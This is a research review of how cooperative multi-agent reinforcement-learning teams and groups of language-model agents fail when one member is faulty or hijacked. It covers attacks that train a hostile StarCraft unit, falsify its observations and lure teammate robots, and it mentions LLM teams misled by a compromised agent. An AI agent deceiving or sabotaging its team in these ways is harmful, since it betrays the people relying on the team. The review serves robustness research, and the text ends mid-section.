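# Do findings about fragile reinforcement-learning teams hold for groups of language-model agents?

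## The two kinds of team and how to measure the harm one member does

A multi-agent system is a set of programs that act in a shared environment, and a team is a multi-agent system whose members have the same goal. The members may be warehouse robots or copies of a chatbot that write software together. A deviant member is one that acts against the team's goal because it is faulty, has been hijacked or was designed to. The damage it does depends partly on its abilities and partly on how the other members respond. Two research fields study that response, but they build their teams so differently that a finding from one may not hold in the other.

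### Teams trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Over very many repetitions, training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule for choosing its next action based on what it has observed so far, to increase the expected total reward. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, treats a shared reward as the defining feature of the cooperative case. The team receives one reward per step, and every member learns from it.

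Each member of such a team usually observes only part of the environment. At each step, all members act at once, and each chooses its action based on its own past observations and actions. The formal model is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). Because no member sees what the others see, a good policy has to anticipate what they will do, and training gives each member a lot of practice at anticipating these particular teammates.

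The most common way to train such a team is centralized training with decentralized execution. The training procedure may use all agents' information, including the true state of the simulated world, but afterwards each agent acts only on its own observations. *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on a team trained this way with an algorithm called QMIX. In QMIX, each agent has a network that scores its available actions. During training, a "mixing" network combines the scores of the chosen actions with the full state to estimate the team's total reward, and the training procedure uses the error in that estimate to correct the agents' networks.

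Any fragility that results may not come from the centralized part. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) proved in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that one central critic and a set of separate critics push the agents' policies in the same direction on average, once the critics' estimates have converged. A critic is the component that estimates how good an action is. Their example is the Climb Game, in which two agents each pick one of three actions. If both pick the first, the team earns 11. If only one does, the team earns −30 or 0, depending on the other's choice. Against a partner that still picks at random, the first action is worth (11 − 30 + 0)/3, or about −6.3, so both agents drift towards something safer and never find the best joint choice. A central critic assigns the best pair of actions its true value of 11, but the average update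 is the same because it still depends on how often the partner picks the first action.

The theorem covers learning, not deviant members, but the example shows the relevant mechanism. Each agent learns the best reply to its partners' current habits, with or without a central critic. The useful category is therefore the co-trained team, whose agents learned their behaviour by playing together for a shared reward.

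### Groups of language models

A language-model collective is a group of language-model agents that work on a task and exchange messages in natural language. Its members have normally not been trained together. A developer takes a model already trained on a huge body of general text, writes a prompt that assigns it a role (planner, programmer, reviewer), and connects it to others. In the typical game-playing set-up that Amato describes, hand-written code turns the state of the game into text, the prompt lists the rules and legal moves, the model picks a move, and more code carries it out. Nothing in this process adjusts the model to its teammates. Some researchers train language models jointly for a shared reward, but that is still the exception.

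Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, lists seven differences between the two kinds of team. One of them, the form of communication, affects what a deviant member can do. In classical multi-agent reinforcement learning, any communication between agents goes through a narrow channel of a few symbols or numbers. In a language-model collective, every message is free text and can carry a plan, a criticism or a well-written argument for a false conclusion. A misbehaving unit in a video game cannot send such an argument. The deviant member's role also matters, because a reviewer that approves everything causes a different problem from a programmer that writes bad code. In some systems, the number of members can also change during the task because a lead agent can start new ones.

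### The claim to be tested, and two predictions

Co-trained teams can collapse when one member misbehaves. A StarCraft team that wins nearly every game can lose nearly every game once a single unit does so. A common explanation is that each member has adapted to the others' fixed conventions and can't respond sensibly to behaviour outside them. A convention is an arbitrary rule of coordination that works only if the partners share it, like driving on the left.

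*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) makes the idea precise. It calls each joint solution of a game a convention, and calls two conventions incompatible if a player from one and a player from the other do not together make a solution. The paper tests this in a version of the cooking game Overcooked, where two cooks who cannot talk must settle on one of three recipes. Agents that learned together succeeded in 100% of episodes with their training partners and in 18.75% with partners they had not met. The choice of recipe explains only part of the gap, because agents from different training runs often failed together even when both had settled on the same dish. Their conventions also included more arbitrary details of timing or movement. The agents were trained with independent PPO, which has no central critic, so the result is also direct evidence that co-training can produce private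 conventions without centralization.

Training agents in more varied environments does not necessarily prepare them for new partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports that, in a foraging task, agents trained across many environments coped well with new goal locations but still performed worse with new partners.

These experiments show that co-trained agents do badly with competent strangers. But a competent stranger is trying to help, so the experiments don't establish that conventions explain the damage done by a deviant. Lin and colleagues hypothesized more broadly that the cooperation that makes a team strong also exposes it to the failure of one member. That could be true even of a team with no arbitrary conventions, because its members rely on each other's work.

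On the convention account, groups of language models should be less fragile than reinforcement-learning teams. Agents that never adapted to particular partners have no private conventions to break, and a model that can reason in words about an odd partner may work out what is wrong and plan around it. Amato reviews tests in which other researchers paired language models with copies of themselves or with unfamiliar partners, and observes that the models "don't seem to degrade when the partner changes". He adds that the models received the rules in plain language and hand-built aids which the reinforcement-learning agents did not have.

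Newer evidence concerns partners that are unreliable, not just unfamiliar. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) wrote 324 scenarios in which a model decides three times in a row whether to rely on an imperfect partner, check its work, help it or take over. Each scenario specifies all the costs and probabilities, so the best choice at each stage can be calculated. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 314 scenarios. The six other models often checked when they should not have. In the 32 cases where skipping the check was right, Claude Sonnet 5 checked in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. This is wasteful, but it shows too little trust rather than too much. However, the partners fail according to stated rules, and none of them tries to persuade the model of anything.

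The rival prediction is that language models will be more likely to go along with a deviant member, because they accept fluent messages. *Credulity* here means that teammates change their own answers or actions for the worse because of what a deviant member says or does. The term describes behaviour, not an inner state. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) summarizes earlier studies as showing that language-model teams are highly sensitive to incorrect information and open to deceptive messages from a compromised agent.

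Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, measured something close to this. They gave small models a question and the answers of two peers, one always right in earlier rounds and the other always wrong. When the peers swapped roles at test time, accuracy mostly changed little, because the models judged the current messages and largely ignored the track record. When both peers were wrong, accuracy fell sharply. On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen 2.5-3B scored 64.9% alone. When it saw both peers' answers and reasoning, it scored 86.5% with one peer right and 48.7% with both wrong. When it saw only their final answers, it scored 73.0% with one peer right and 5.4% with both wrong.

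The model's fall from 64.9% alone to 5.4% with bad peers is a fairly pure case of credulity, but two things limit what this proves. First, these are very small models, and Zhou and colleagues had trained them in a setting where one of the two peers was always right. Following a peer helped there, so some of the collapse is a habit learned in training. Second, with one bad peer and one good one, the model did better than it did alone.

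The two predictions can both be true. A collective might take in any competent newcomer without performing worse and still follow a dishonest one into serious failure. A single "robustness" score would not distinguish the two, so the rest of the comparison needs several scores.

### Four scores and the losses between them

The following scheme is original to this report, though parts of it have precedents. It scores the same team on the same task under four conditions. The numbers are invented for illustration.

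| Condition | Example score |
|---|---|
| Intact: all members present and working for the goal | 100 |
| Absent: one member missing, and the rest prepared for it | 80 |
| Stranger: an equally able newcomer in that member's place | 90 |
| Deviant: a member acting against the goal in that place | 50 |

*Lost contribution* is the score a team loses because one member's work is missing. It equals intact minus absent, here 100 − 80 = 20. Any team would suffer this loss, however sensible its members. The absent score should come from a team prepared for the absence. If an experimenter removes a member without warning, the others may wait for it, and the measured drop will include the effect of surprise as well as the missing work. Preparing a co-trained team means retraining it with one agent fewer, while for a language-model collective it may be enough to tell the others and redistribute the tasks.

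Reinforcement learning uses a similar quantity. Zhang explains that some training methods credit an agent with the difference between the team's return and the return the team would have had if that agent's action were averaged out. These methods use the difference to reward the right agent, and they calculate it without letting the teammates reorganize.

*Added harm* is the team's score with the member absent minus its score with the member present and deviant, here 80 − 50 = 30. The total drop from 100 to 50 therefore consists of 20 points from losing the member's work and 30 points of added harm. If a study reports only the total drop, readers can't tell whether the member damaged the team or the team merely lost that member's work. Added harm is negative when a deviant member still does enough useful work to leave the team better off than if the member were absent.

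*Convention loss* is the score a team loses when an equally able stranger replaces a member. Here it is 100 − 90 = 10, the intact team's score minus its score with the stranger. The idea goes back to *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), in which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues trained the same kind of agents several times and then mixed agents from different runs. The score with the original partners is the self-play score, and the score with partners from another run or another model is the cross-play score. On one laser-tag map, the mixed pairs lost 34.2% of the original score, but they lost almost nothing where the game needed no coordination. The method transfers to teams, but the percentage doesn't, because laser-tag players compete against each other.

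Convention loss is measured in a separate comparison, with a well-meaning newcomer, so it isn't part of the sum of 20 and 30. It can still help interpret the harm a deviant does. If even a willing and able stranger lowers the team's score a lot, some of the added harm probably comes from the teammates' rigidity rather than the deviant's cleverness. If the stranger doesn't lower the score, conventions are a poor explanation for the deviant's harm. In the example, the team scores 10 points more with the stranger than with an empty seat (90 against 80), but a team with very rigid conventions could score less with the stranger than with the seat empty.

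Added harm has two parts. *Direct damage* is what the deviant does by its own acts, such as deleting a file or casting a wrong vote. *Credulity* is the rest, the damage that passes through misled teammates. Separating them requires another run in which the deviant acts as before but the teammates behave as they would if its seat were empty, for instance because the experimenter withholds its messages. If the team scores 65 in that run, direct damage is 80 − 65 = 15 and credulity is 65 − 50 = 15. The split is clearest in a discussion that ends in a vote, because the experimenter can count who changed their answer. In a physical task it is only approximate, since teammates ought to respond to a changed situation, and a good response may reduce the damage. The credulity figure then turns negative and is better called compensation.

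### What gets in the way of a comparison

Even with all of these scores in hand, a co-trained team and a language-model collective would differ in more than the matter at issue.

The members of a co-trained team have practised together, whereas the members of a collective may be copies of one model with different prompts. Even without practice, copies share vocabulary, habits of reasoning and blind spots. A "stranger" to such a team should therefore be a different model. Many experiments only replace one copy with another, which can make the convention loss look like zero because of how the experiment is designed.

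The deviants also differ, often greatly. In work on reinforcement learning, the deviant is typically an adversary trained over many trials against a fixed team to find what hurts it most. In work on language models, it is usually a model simply prompted to do harm. If the prompted saboteur does less damage, that may be more because it is a weaker attacker than because the team is more robust. The kind of disturbance matters a lot even within reinforcement learning. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compares random, worst-case and learned disturbances, applied to one agent or to all, in more than 82,000 experiments on simulated robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids. Policies that withstood disturbed actions in every agent could still fail when a single agent received false observations.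 The harmful policy in that study also had only a fifth of the weight in the single agent's behaviour, with the rest going to the normal policy, so its "one bad agent" is much milder than a member wholly under an attacker's control.

The harm one member does also depends on redundancy, meaning whether the others can do without that member. In some of Chu and Huang's scenarios, a task succeeds only if both contributions are good, while in others one good contribution is enough. The same estimate of a partner's reliability can call for different actions in the two cases. Redundancy protects a team less when contributions tend to fail together, as they may among copies of one model.

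The kitchen of Biswas and colleagues is the extreme case. Every dish needs an ingredient from each cook, so a cook left alone delivers nothing. The score is 100 with the team intact and must be 0 with one member absent, so lost contribution takes up the whole range. Even a skilled deviant could not produce any added harm there, and the score could not reveal whether its partner was gullible. A group of five that answers a question by majority vote is near the other extreme. It loses little when one member is absent, so almost all the harm a deviant does has to come from changing the other members' minds.

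## One misbehaving unit in a trained StarCraft team

A small StarCraft army needs each member less than the two-cook kitchen does but more than the five-way vote does. Four soldiers can fight without the fifth, but they may well lose. Lin and colleagues turned one of a team's five units against it, in what they believed was the first study of a cooperative reinforcement-learning team under attack. The team collapsed. The paper's numbers fit the simple explanation that four units were now fighting five at least as well as they fit the usual explanation, which blames joint training.

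The battle comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of test scenarios built on the video game StarCraft II. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) describes the rules. A separate agent controls each unit on one side and sees only what is within a fixed distance of that unit. The game's built-in script controls the enemy. Lin and colleagues chose the map 2s3z, where each side has two Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three Zealots, which fight at close quarters. Robustness researchers still use this map, for example in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

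The team earns reward for the damage it does, plus 10 points for each enemy it kills and 200 for winning. The benchmark then rescales the total so that the maximum is 20 (*Shapley Machine*, 2025). A team that is still fighting when time runs out loses.

### How QMIX turns five sets of values into one

A living unit on this map has up to ten actions: moving in four directions, stopping, and attacking each of five enemies. Five units therefore have up to 100,000 joint actions at every step, and no unit sees enough of the battlefield to compare them. The training algorithm, QMIX, avoids this comparison by restricting its mixing network so that the team's estimated value never falls when the value of one agent's action rises. Formally, ∂Q_tot/∂Q_a ≥ 0 for every agent *a*, where Q_a is the value of that agent's action and Q_tot is the team's estimated value.

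The mixing network satisfies this condition because all its weights are zero or positive. A second set of networks calculates those weights from the full state of the battle, so the same individual values can count for more or less as the fight develops. An older method, value decomposition networks, adds up the individual values. In both methods, if each unit picks the action with its own highest value, the five choices together also have the highest estimated team value, so the units can fight without the mixing network.

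The restriction limits what QMIX can represent, as Rashid and colleagues show with a game for two agents and two actions, A and B. If both choose B, the team scores 8. If only one does, it scores 1, and if neither does, it scores 2. An agent should therefore choose B with a partner that chooses B, and A with a partner that chooses A. QMIX can't represent this exactly, because it has to rank an agent's actions in one order whatever the partner is doing at that moment. It still finds the best pair, B and B. But if the partner then switched to A, the trained agent would keep choosing B, and the team would score 1 when it could have scored 2. The convention account predicts this kind of small loss, since it comes from the loyal agent's fixed habit and not from the partner's missing work.

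StarCraft units have more chance to adjust than the agents in this one-shot game because they act many times in a battle and can see the last actions of nearby teammates. How well they use that information depends on what they encountered in training. In the set-up of Rashid and colleagues, all agents start by acting at random, then the share of random actions falls to 5% over the first 50,000 steps and stays there. A fully trained team has therefore practised a lot recently with partners that make occasional mistakes, but almost never with one that is useless for a whole battle.

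### Turning one Stalker against the other four

Lin and colleagues chose one Stalker and left the other four units with the policies they had learned. Because those four policies no longer changed, the attacker could treat the teammates as part of the environment, like the terrain or the enemy, which reduced the attack to an ordinary single-agent reinforcement-learning problem. They then trained a new policy for the Stalker to minimize the team's total reward. This training required many games with the teammates but no look inside their networks, and it produced an adversary fitted to that particular team.

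An attacker who can't take over a unit may still be able to tamper with what it senses, so Lin and colleagues added a second step. They falsified the Stalker's observations, a set of 96 numbers between −1 and 1, until its own, unaltered network chose the action that the adversary wanted. A standard method for fooling image classifiers did poorly. The team still won 28.7% of its games, far more than when the Stalker acted at random.

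Changing a single number, such as the Stalker's health, tended to raise or lower the values of all its actions together, so the researchers altered the numbers in pairs, looking for pairs that raised the value of the intended action and lowered the rest. They also penalized the adversary in training for choosing actions that the Stalker's network rated far below its top-rated one, because those were hard to induce. With both refinements, false observations cut the team's reward by 10.62 points, compared with 10.65 for direct control, and the team won none of its games. The changes to all 96 numbers added up to only 8.3 on average. Unlike training the adversary, this version of the attack requires access to the Stalker's network.

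A corrupted sensor feed can therefore do as much harm as a hijacked unit. The other four units face nearly the same behaviour either way, so the rest of the argument can assume direct control, which is simpler.

### Most of the collapse needs no adversary

Lin and colleagues compared their trained adversary with cruder ways of choosing the Stalker's actions, and ran 500 games for each.

| How the Stalker chooses its actions | Games won | Average reward |
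|---|---|---|
| Normal trained policy | 99.8% | 20.00 |
| At random | 3.4% | 11.10 |
| Lowest estimated value for the team | 1.41% | 10.58 |
| Lowest value in its own network | 1.0% | 10.52 |
| Trained adversary | 0% | 9.39 |
| Trained adversary with the penalty | 0% | 9.35 |

(The paper's abstract gives 98.9% for the undisturbed team, not 99.8%. Nothing in the argument depends on which is right.)

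The row for random actions fits poorly with the usual reading. A Stalker that acts at random has no strategy and doesn't exploit anyone's conventions, yet the team won only 17 of 500 games with it. Random behaviour accounts for 96.4 of the 99.8 percentage points by which the win rate fell, and for 8.9 of the 10.6 points of lost reward. Training an adversary did very little further damage, at least by the headline measure.

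Such a Stalker is close to useless in a fight. The benchmark disables the automatic retaliation units have in the ordinary game, so a unit shoots only when its agent selects an attack. The random Stalker may still draw some enemy fire and land an occasional shot, which perhaps explains why it did slightly less harm than the ones below it in the table.

The two "lowest value" rows describe nearly the same attack. Since the team's value can't fall when an agent's value rises, the action with the lowest value for the Stalker also has the lowest estimated value for the team, apart from ties. The gap between 1.0% and 1.41% is about two games in 500. In both cases, Lin and colleagues saw the Stalker walk out of the enemy's sight and stay there, even after its team had been destroyed. This is the closest the paper comes to testing a missing agent. The average reward was 10.52 with the Stalker out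 of the fight and 9.39 with the trained adversary. By this comparison, the Stalker's absence accounts for about nine-tenths of the lost reward (9.5 of 10.6 points), and the adversary's skill accounts for the remaining 1.1.

Even the trained adversary spent most of the battle hiding. It left the team at once, waited until its teammates were almost beaten, then approached the enemy and usually backed away before it died. Lin and colleagues also sometimes saw it lure teammates away, but they don't report how often, and the 1.1 points limit how much such tactics can have mattered on average.

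The other four units had little way to tell what was happening. Under the benchmark's rules, a unit sees only living teammates within its sight range, so a teammate that has walked out of range looks exactly like one that has died. Trained agents are used to missing teammates because units die in most battles, but a well-trained team would seldom be one short at the very start, with all five enemies at full strength.

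### Would four prepared units have done better?

These results don't isolate the lost contribution, because the four units were not prepared for the absence and their score of 10.52 also reflects their failure to reorganize. A team trained with only four units should score at least 10.52 if its training succeeded, and it might score much higher. The lost contribution is therefore at most 9.5 points of reward and could be far smaller. The more a prepared team could recover, the more of the loss the convention account could explain.

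A simple model of combat suggests that the recovery would be small. If all units are equally strong and each can hit any enemy, an army's fighting strength grows with the square of its numbers (Lanchester's square law), so five units beat four with √(5² − 4²) = 3 left. In this model, a small deficit turns an even battle into certain defeat because the side that falls behind also loses units faster. This happens even if the team has no conventions to disrupt.

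Real tactics can beat the model, though. Rashid and colleagues trained QMIX on several battles in which the enemy had one extra unit from the start, so the learners were fully prepared for being outnumbered. They also tested a scripted rule that sends the whole team against the nearest enemy until it dies and then moves on to the next. These are the shares of games won:

| Battle | QMIX | Scripted rule |
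|---|---|---|
| 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots on each side (2s3z) | 99% | 90% |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side | 97% | 42% |
| The same, but the enemy has a sixth Zealot | 2% | 0% |
| 10 Marines against 11 | 97% | 12% |
| 5 Marines against 6 | 70% | 0% |

The second and third rows are the closest parallel to the experiment of Lin and colleagues because they involve the same unit types and a change of one unit. QMIX fell from 97% to 2% even though it had trained on the unequal battle. If four prepared units on 2s3z did equally badly, lost contribution would explain about 98 of the 99.8 percentage points, leaving almost nothing for conventions to explain. The scripted rule's result supports the same explanation. The rule has no private conventions, because anyone can read it, but it still fell from 42% to 0% with one extra Zealot.

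The Marine battle is the counterexample, because five Marines should lose to six under the square law, yet QMIX won 70% of the time. If four prepared units on 2s3z could match that, the lost contribution of the fifth would explain only about 30 percentage points of the drop in win rate. The other 70 would be added harm, probably mostly because the teammates did not reorganize. It is also possible to win more than the 2% that QMIX managed in the Zealot battle. Rashid and colleagues suspected that the learners had not explored enough to find good tactics on the hardest scenarios, and Li and colleagues mention later work that reached the best results on this benchmark just by tuning QMIX.

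The collapse on 2s3z may be mostly due to the loss of one unit's contribution. The evidence favors this explanation, but Lin and colleagues did not run the experiment that would decide it, which is to train one Stalker and three Zealots against the full enemy army. Rashid and colleagues report that a training run takes 8 to 16 hours on a single consumer graphics card, and they recommend five runs, so this baseline would have taken at most 80 hours of computing. Removing a Stalker from the scripted team would have taken even less computing, and would show how much a team's performance drops when it has no learned habits to disrupt.

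A direct test of conventions would replace the misbehaving unit with a competent Stalker from another training run. In the standard QMIX set-up, one network controls all five units and receives a label identifying the unit it is acting for, so the units share all their habits, useful or arbitrary. If they fought badly alongside a Stalker with different habits, that would be evidence for the convention account. The paper doesn't report a win rate for this test, and the 0% win rate with a hostile Stalker can't substitute for it.

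Lin and colleagues proposed two defences. Each agent could estimate how its teammates value their actions and use this to spot one that misbehaves. Alternatively, training could treat every agent as a possible adversary, so that the others practise responding. Both defences help only if the remaining units have a good response available. If four units can't beat five however well they fight, the team will lose even if it identifies the misbehaving unit.

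### Tuning a team for reward

If co-training does make teams fragile, teams tuned harder for their shared reward might suffer more when something goes wrong. Li and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale by varying 15 hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training, such as the size of the networks or how much each update changes them. Developers normally choose the settings that give the highest reward in an undisturbed simulator.

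The study covers 18 tasks: six with robot hands, six with drones, three with road traffic and three with the voltage of an electricity network. Combining these tasks with 34 variants of the settings and five random starting points gives about 3,000 trained teams. Each team was tested under 27 conditions, so most of the 82,620 experiments are repeated tests of the same teams. The work took about 230,000 hours on graphics cards.

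One of the 27 conditions was undisturbed. In 13 others, Li and colleagues measured *robustness*, the reward a team earns while a disturbance continues. Six of the disturbances falsified observations, six altered actions, and one changed the environment, for instance the density of obstacles. In the remaining 13, they measured *resilience*, the reward a team earns when it starts from the situation left by a disturbance that has stopped. Some policies recovered well from a bad starting position but failed under continuing noise because they lacked fine control.

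Under mild disturbances, teams with higher undisturbed rewards were usually also more robust. That relationship weakened as the disturbances grew stronger, and some changes to the settings that raised cooperative reward made robustness and resilience much worse. In half of the tasks, the settings mattered more than the choice among the three training algorithms. High reward in the simulator is therefore a poor predictor of how a team will handle strong disturbances, though it doesn't reliably make a team fragile.

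Several settings helped with cooperation, robustness and resilience together:

- A faster learning rate for the critic than for the policies it judges.
- The Leaky ReLU activation function, which lets a weak signal through where the ordinary version outputs zero. The researchers think that units silenced in training can otherwise switch on under unfamiliar conditions and introduce errors.
- More exploration in training, for two of the three algorithms (MAPPO and HAPPO).
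- Early stopping, which here means keeping the best saved version of a team instead of the last one.

Early stopping helps partly by definition, because Li and colleagues defined the best version as the one with the highest combined score for cooperation, robustness and resilience. They chose the best settings for each task by the same combined score, which probably inflates the average gains they report of 53% in cooperation, 35% in robustness and 60% in resilience. The same settings also improved ERNIE, a training method designed for robustness, which is a fairer check because they had not used ERNIE to select the settings.

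Two common techniques for stabilizing training, generalized advantage estimation and PopArt, made all three scores worse on average. So did parameter sharing, where one network controls every agent, as in the standard StarCraft set-up. Li and colleagues suggest that a shared policy relies on all agents behaving alike, so it suffers more when some are disturbed. This is close to the convention account. However, sharing also lowered the undisturbed score, so the added fragility did not come with better teamwork. Sharing helped when the agents were interchangeable, and in additional tests it improved results on StarCraft.

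The comparison of algorithms gives a better hint. MADDPG was the most robust to disturbed actions, which Li and colleagues attribute to the random noise it adds to every agent's actions throughout training. Because of this noise, agents never train with perfectly reliable partners. But the noise also affects each agent's own actions, so the result doesn't show that training with unreliable partners made MADDPG more robust.

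The study can't settle what happened on 2s3z. It didn't test QMIX, because most of its tasks need continuous control. Its closest equivalent to a hijacked Stalker is a single agent with a learned harmful policy, but the paper describes this condition inconsistently. The main text gives the harmful policy one-fifth weight, while the appendix gives it complete control of the agent. None of the 27 conditions removes an agent and retrains the rest. Team sizes also vary, from 6 to 38 agents in the voltage tasks alone, so disturbing one agent can affect a sixth of a team or less than a thirtieth.

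## One robot that draws others away from the group

In StarCraft, losing one fighter may be enough to lose the battle, so we can't tell from a defeat whether the adversary also misled its teammates. It is easier to tell in a gathering task. If ten robots must meet in one place and one refuses, the other nine can still meet. If one of those nine ends up elsewhere, the robot that refused has probably drawn it away.

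*Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes this experiment with ten small wheeled robots. In a simulator, the robots learned to gather using MAPPO, an algorithm with a central critic. They then used the same policies in a real room, where an adversary, also trained in the simulator, controlled one of them. Simin Li, the paper's first author, also led the hyperparameter study.

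The attack assumes an adversary with limited powers. The adversary can't choose which robot it controls, alter what the others sense or look inside their networks. In the simulator it has access to the full state, but in the room it acts only on its own robot's observations.

### A reward for changing what teammates do

Lin and colleagues rewarded their hijacked Stalker only for lowering the team's reward, and it learned mostly to hide. Li and colleagues added a second reward for influencing teammates:

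r_AMI = r_α + λ · I

Here r_α is the adversary's ordinary reward, which in the gathering task is the distance between all the robots. The term I measures the adversary's influence on the other agents, and λ sets the weight of that influence. The value of λ was 0.003 for the robots and ranged from 0.03 to 0.1 in StarCraft.

Two more components, both used only in training, supply the influence term. One is a network that learns to predict each teammate's next action from the current state and everyone's current actions. The other, the "targeted adversarial oracle", is a reinforcement-learning agent that picks a target action for each teammate at each step. It receives the adversary's ordinary reward, so it learns which targets hurt the team most in the long run.

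Influence is high when the predicted actions match the targets. In StarCraft, the formula for one teammate reduces to −2(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the target action, averaged over the actions the adversary might take. If p rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the term rises from −1.8 to −1.2. With λ = 0.1, that increase adds 0.06 to the adversary's reward at that step.

A more obvious measure of influence would be mutual information, which is how much one agent's action reveals about another's:

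mutual information = H(teammate's next action) − H(teammate's next action, given the adversary's action)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In both terms, the current state and the teammates' current actions are also known. An adversary can increase this quantity by changing its teammates' behaviour to make it more varied, which raises the first term, or by making its own action a better predictor of what they will do anyway, which lowers the second. A robot that turns left whenever its neighbour is about to turn left would score well without changing what its neighbour does.

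The second way is much easier, because the teammates' policies are fixed and only the adversary's can change. The adversary would therefore conform to the group instead of influencing it, so Li and colleagues removed the second term. The first term alone would reward the adversary for making its teammates act as randomly as possible, so they rewarded it for moving teammates toward the oracle's targets instead.

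Their tests support this choice. Restoring the deleted term weakened the attack, and on one task made it weaker than with no influence reward. Using full mutual information was often worse than using none, and the gap grew with the weight. The filtered term is useful for training an attacker, but it doesn't measure credulity because it doesn't distinguish actions the adversary caused from actions a teammate would have taken anyway.

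### What the ten robots did

Li and colleagues tested their attack and four earlier ones ten times each in the real room. Under the earlier attacks, the adversary moved away and the other nine robots gathered as usual. Under the new attack, a robot left the group and joined the adversary. The adversary's reward averaged 5.43 points more under the new attack than under the best earlier one, and the improvement over each of the four was statistically significant.

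The score includes the adversary's own distance from the others, so a robot that drives into a far corner does direct damage without misleading any other robot. The earlier attacks worked this way. The new attack can also mislead other robots, which is closer to credulity. The photographs show one robot drawn away and eight gathered, but Li and colleagues don't report in how many of the ten trials this happened. They also compare the attacks only with one another, not with a team of nine.

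The experiment doesn't establish why the robot followed. It may have done so because every robot in training was trying to gather, so approaching a neighbour was nearly always right. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) similarly argues that swarm robots trained in simulation with fully cooperative teammates can learn to rely on each other too much. If that is the cause here, the failure has little to do with private conventions. A competent robot from another training run would probably approach its neighbours too, so it might be just as easy to lure.

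### Late arrival and scattered fire

Li and colleagues also tested the attack on 12 simulated tasks, and it beat the earlier attacks on ten. Six of the tasks were StarCraft battles. In the other six, several agents controlled the joints of one simulated body and tried to make it move quickly. Results from those six are weaker evidence about one agent misleading its teammates, because an agent that moves its joints badly slows the body directly.

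The researchers closely examined one StarCraft battle in which ten Marines fight eleven and the adversary controls one of the ten. Its teammates split into two groups, and the first met the whole enemy force while the second was still on its way. Once the fighting began, the Marines spread their shots over many enemies when they should have killed them one at a time. The oracle's targets fit both mistakes. Early on, it encouraged two Marines to go north while others went directly east, and later three to attack different enemies.

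Lanchester's square law, the simple combat model used for the 2s3z battle, gives a rough idea of how much late arrival hurts a team. If ten Marines fight eleven together, the enemy has √(11² − 10²), or about 4.6, units left. If one Marine stays away and nine fight together, the enemy has 6.3 left. If the nine arrive as a group of five and then a group of four (invented sizes), it has 8.9 left. In this example, misleading the teammates does more harm (2.6 extra surviving enemies) than withholding one Marine's help (1.7).

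The real battle can't confirm this division, because the researchers did not compare it with one in which the tenth Marine stood still. In that case too, the other nine might have arrived separately or scattered their fire, because they had always trained as a team of ten. The lured robot is better evidence, since under the earlier attacks the other nine robots gathered normally even though the adversary left them.

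### Misleading teammates without words

The lured robot shows credulity. The robots exchanged no messages, and the adversary influenced its teammates only by moving. Credulity is therefore not unique to language models, although a deviant language model can also influence its teammates with arguments.

However, as in the attack by Lin and colleagues, the adversary trained against teammates with frozen policies, which could not learn from being lured. Robots that continued to learn might soon stop following it. The attack shows that these particular policies have a weakness, but not how easily a deviant robot without such training would find it.

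### Estimating which teammate is hostile

Robots that have trained only with loyal teammates have had no reason to learn when to stop following one. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, largely the same researchers (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) designed a defence that trains each agent to estimate which teammate, if any, is hostile and to act on that estimate. In computing, a Byzantine failure is one in which a member may do anything and the others don't know which member it is.

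In a Bayesian game, chance assigns each player a type at the start, and players who can't see each other's types act on probabilities. Here the two types are loyal and hostile. In training, there is no hostile member with probability 0.5, and each of the N members is the hostile one with probability 0.5/N. An agent's belief is its current set of probabilities for these possibilities. Bayes' rule updates them as the agent observes more:

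p(types | history) ∝ p(types) · p(history | types)

Once a loyal Marine in a team of four has ruled itself out, the probability is 4/7 that nobody is hostile and 1/7 for each of its three teammates. One teammate then walks away from the enemy. If a hostile Marine does this 60% of the time and a loyal one 5% of the time (both figures are invented), the probability that this teammate is hostile rises from 14% to 67%. If the teammate walks away again, and the two moves count as independent evidence, the probability reaches 96%.

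A policy can use the belief to keep cooperating with the other two teammates while relying less on this one. Earlier defences used a single policy chosen to do well on average over all the possibilities, which may be too cautious when everyone is loyal and too trusting when someone is not. Li and colleagues prove that, as time goes to infinity, the belief-based policy does at least as well as that single policy against a worst-case adversary, because the belief converges on the truth. The proof doesn't cover the first moments of a short battle, when the belief may still be wrong.

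Agents can't apply Bayes' rule exactly after training, because they would need to know the others' policies. Li and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to estimate the belief from an agent's own observations, including a summary of past ones. The true types are known in the simulator, so the training procedure can correct the network whenever it assigns them a low probability. Each round of training has four steps:

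1. Draw the types at random and keep them fixed for the episode.
2. Play the episode. The hostile member, if there is one, follows an adversarial policy, and the others follow the team's policy, which takes the belief as an input.
3. Update the adversarial policy to lower the team's reward.
4. Every fifth round (every tenth in the simplest game), also update the team's policy, the critic and the belief network.

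The adversary learns faster than the team so that it has already adapted to the team's current weaknesses when they practise against each other. The researchers first tried making the adversary's updates larger, but this could make training unstable, so they updated the adversary more often instead.

### How well the defence worked

After training, Li and colleagues froze the team, including its belief network, and trained a new adversary against each member in turn. They used three tasks:

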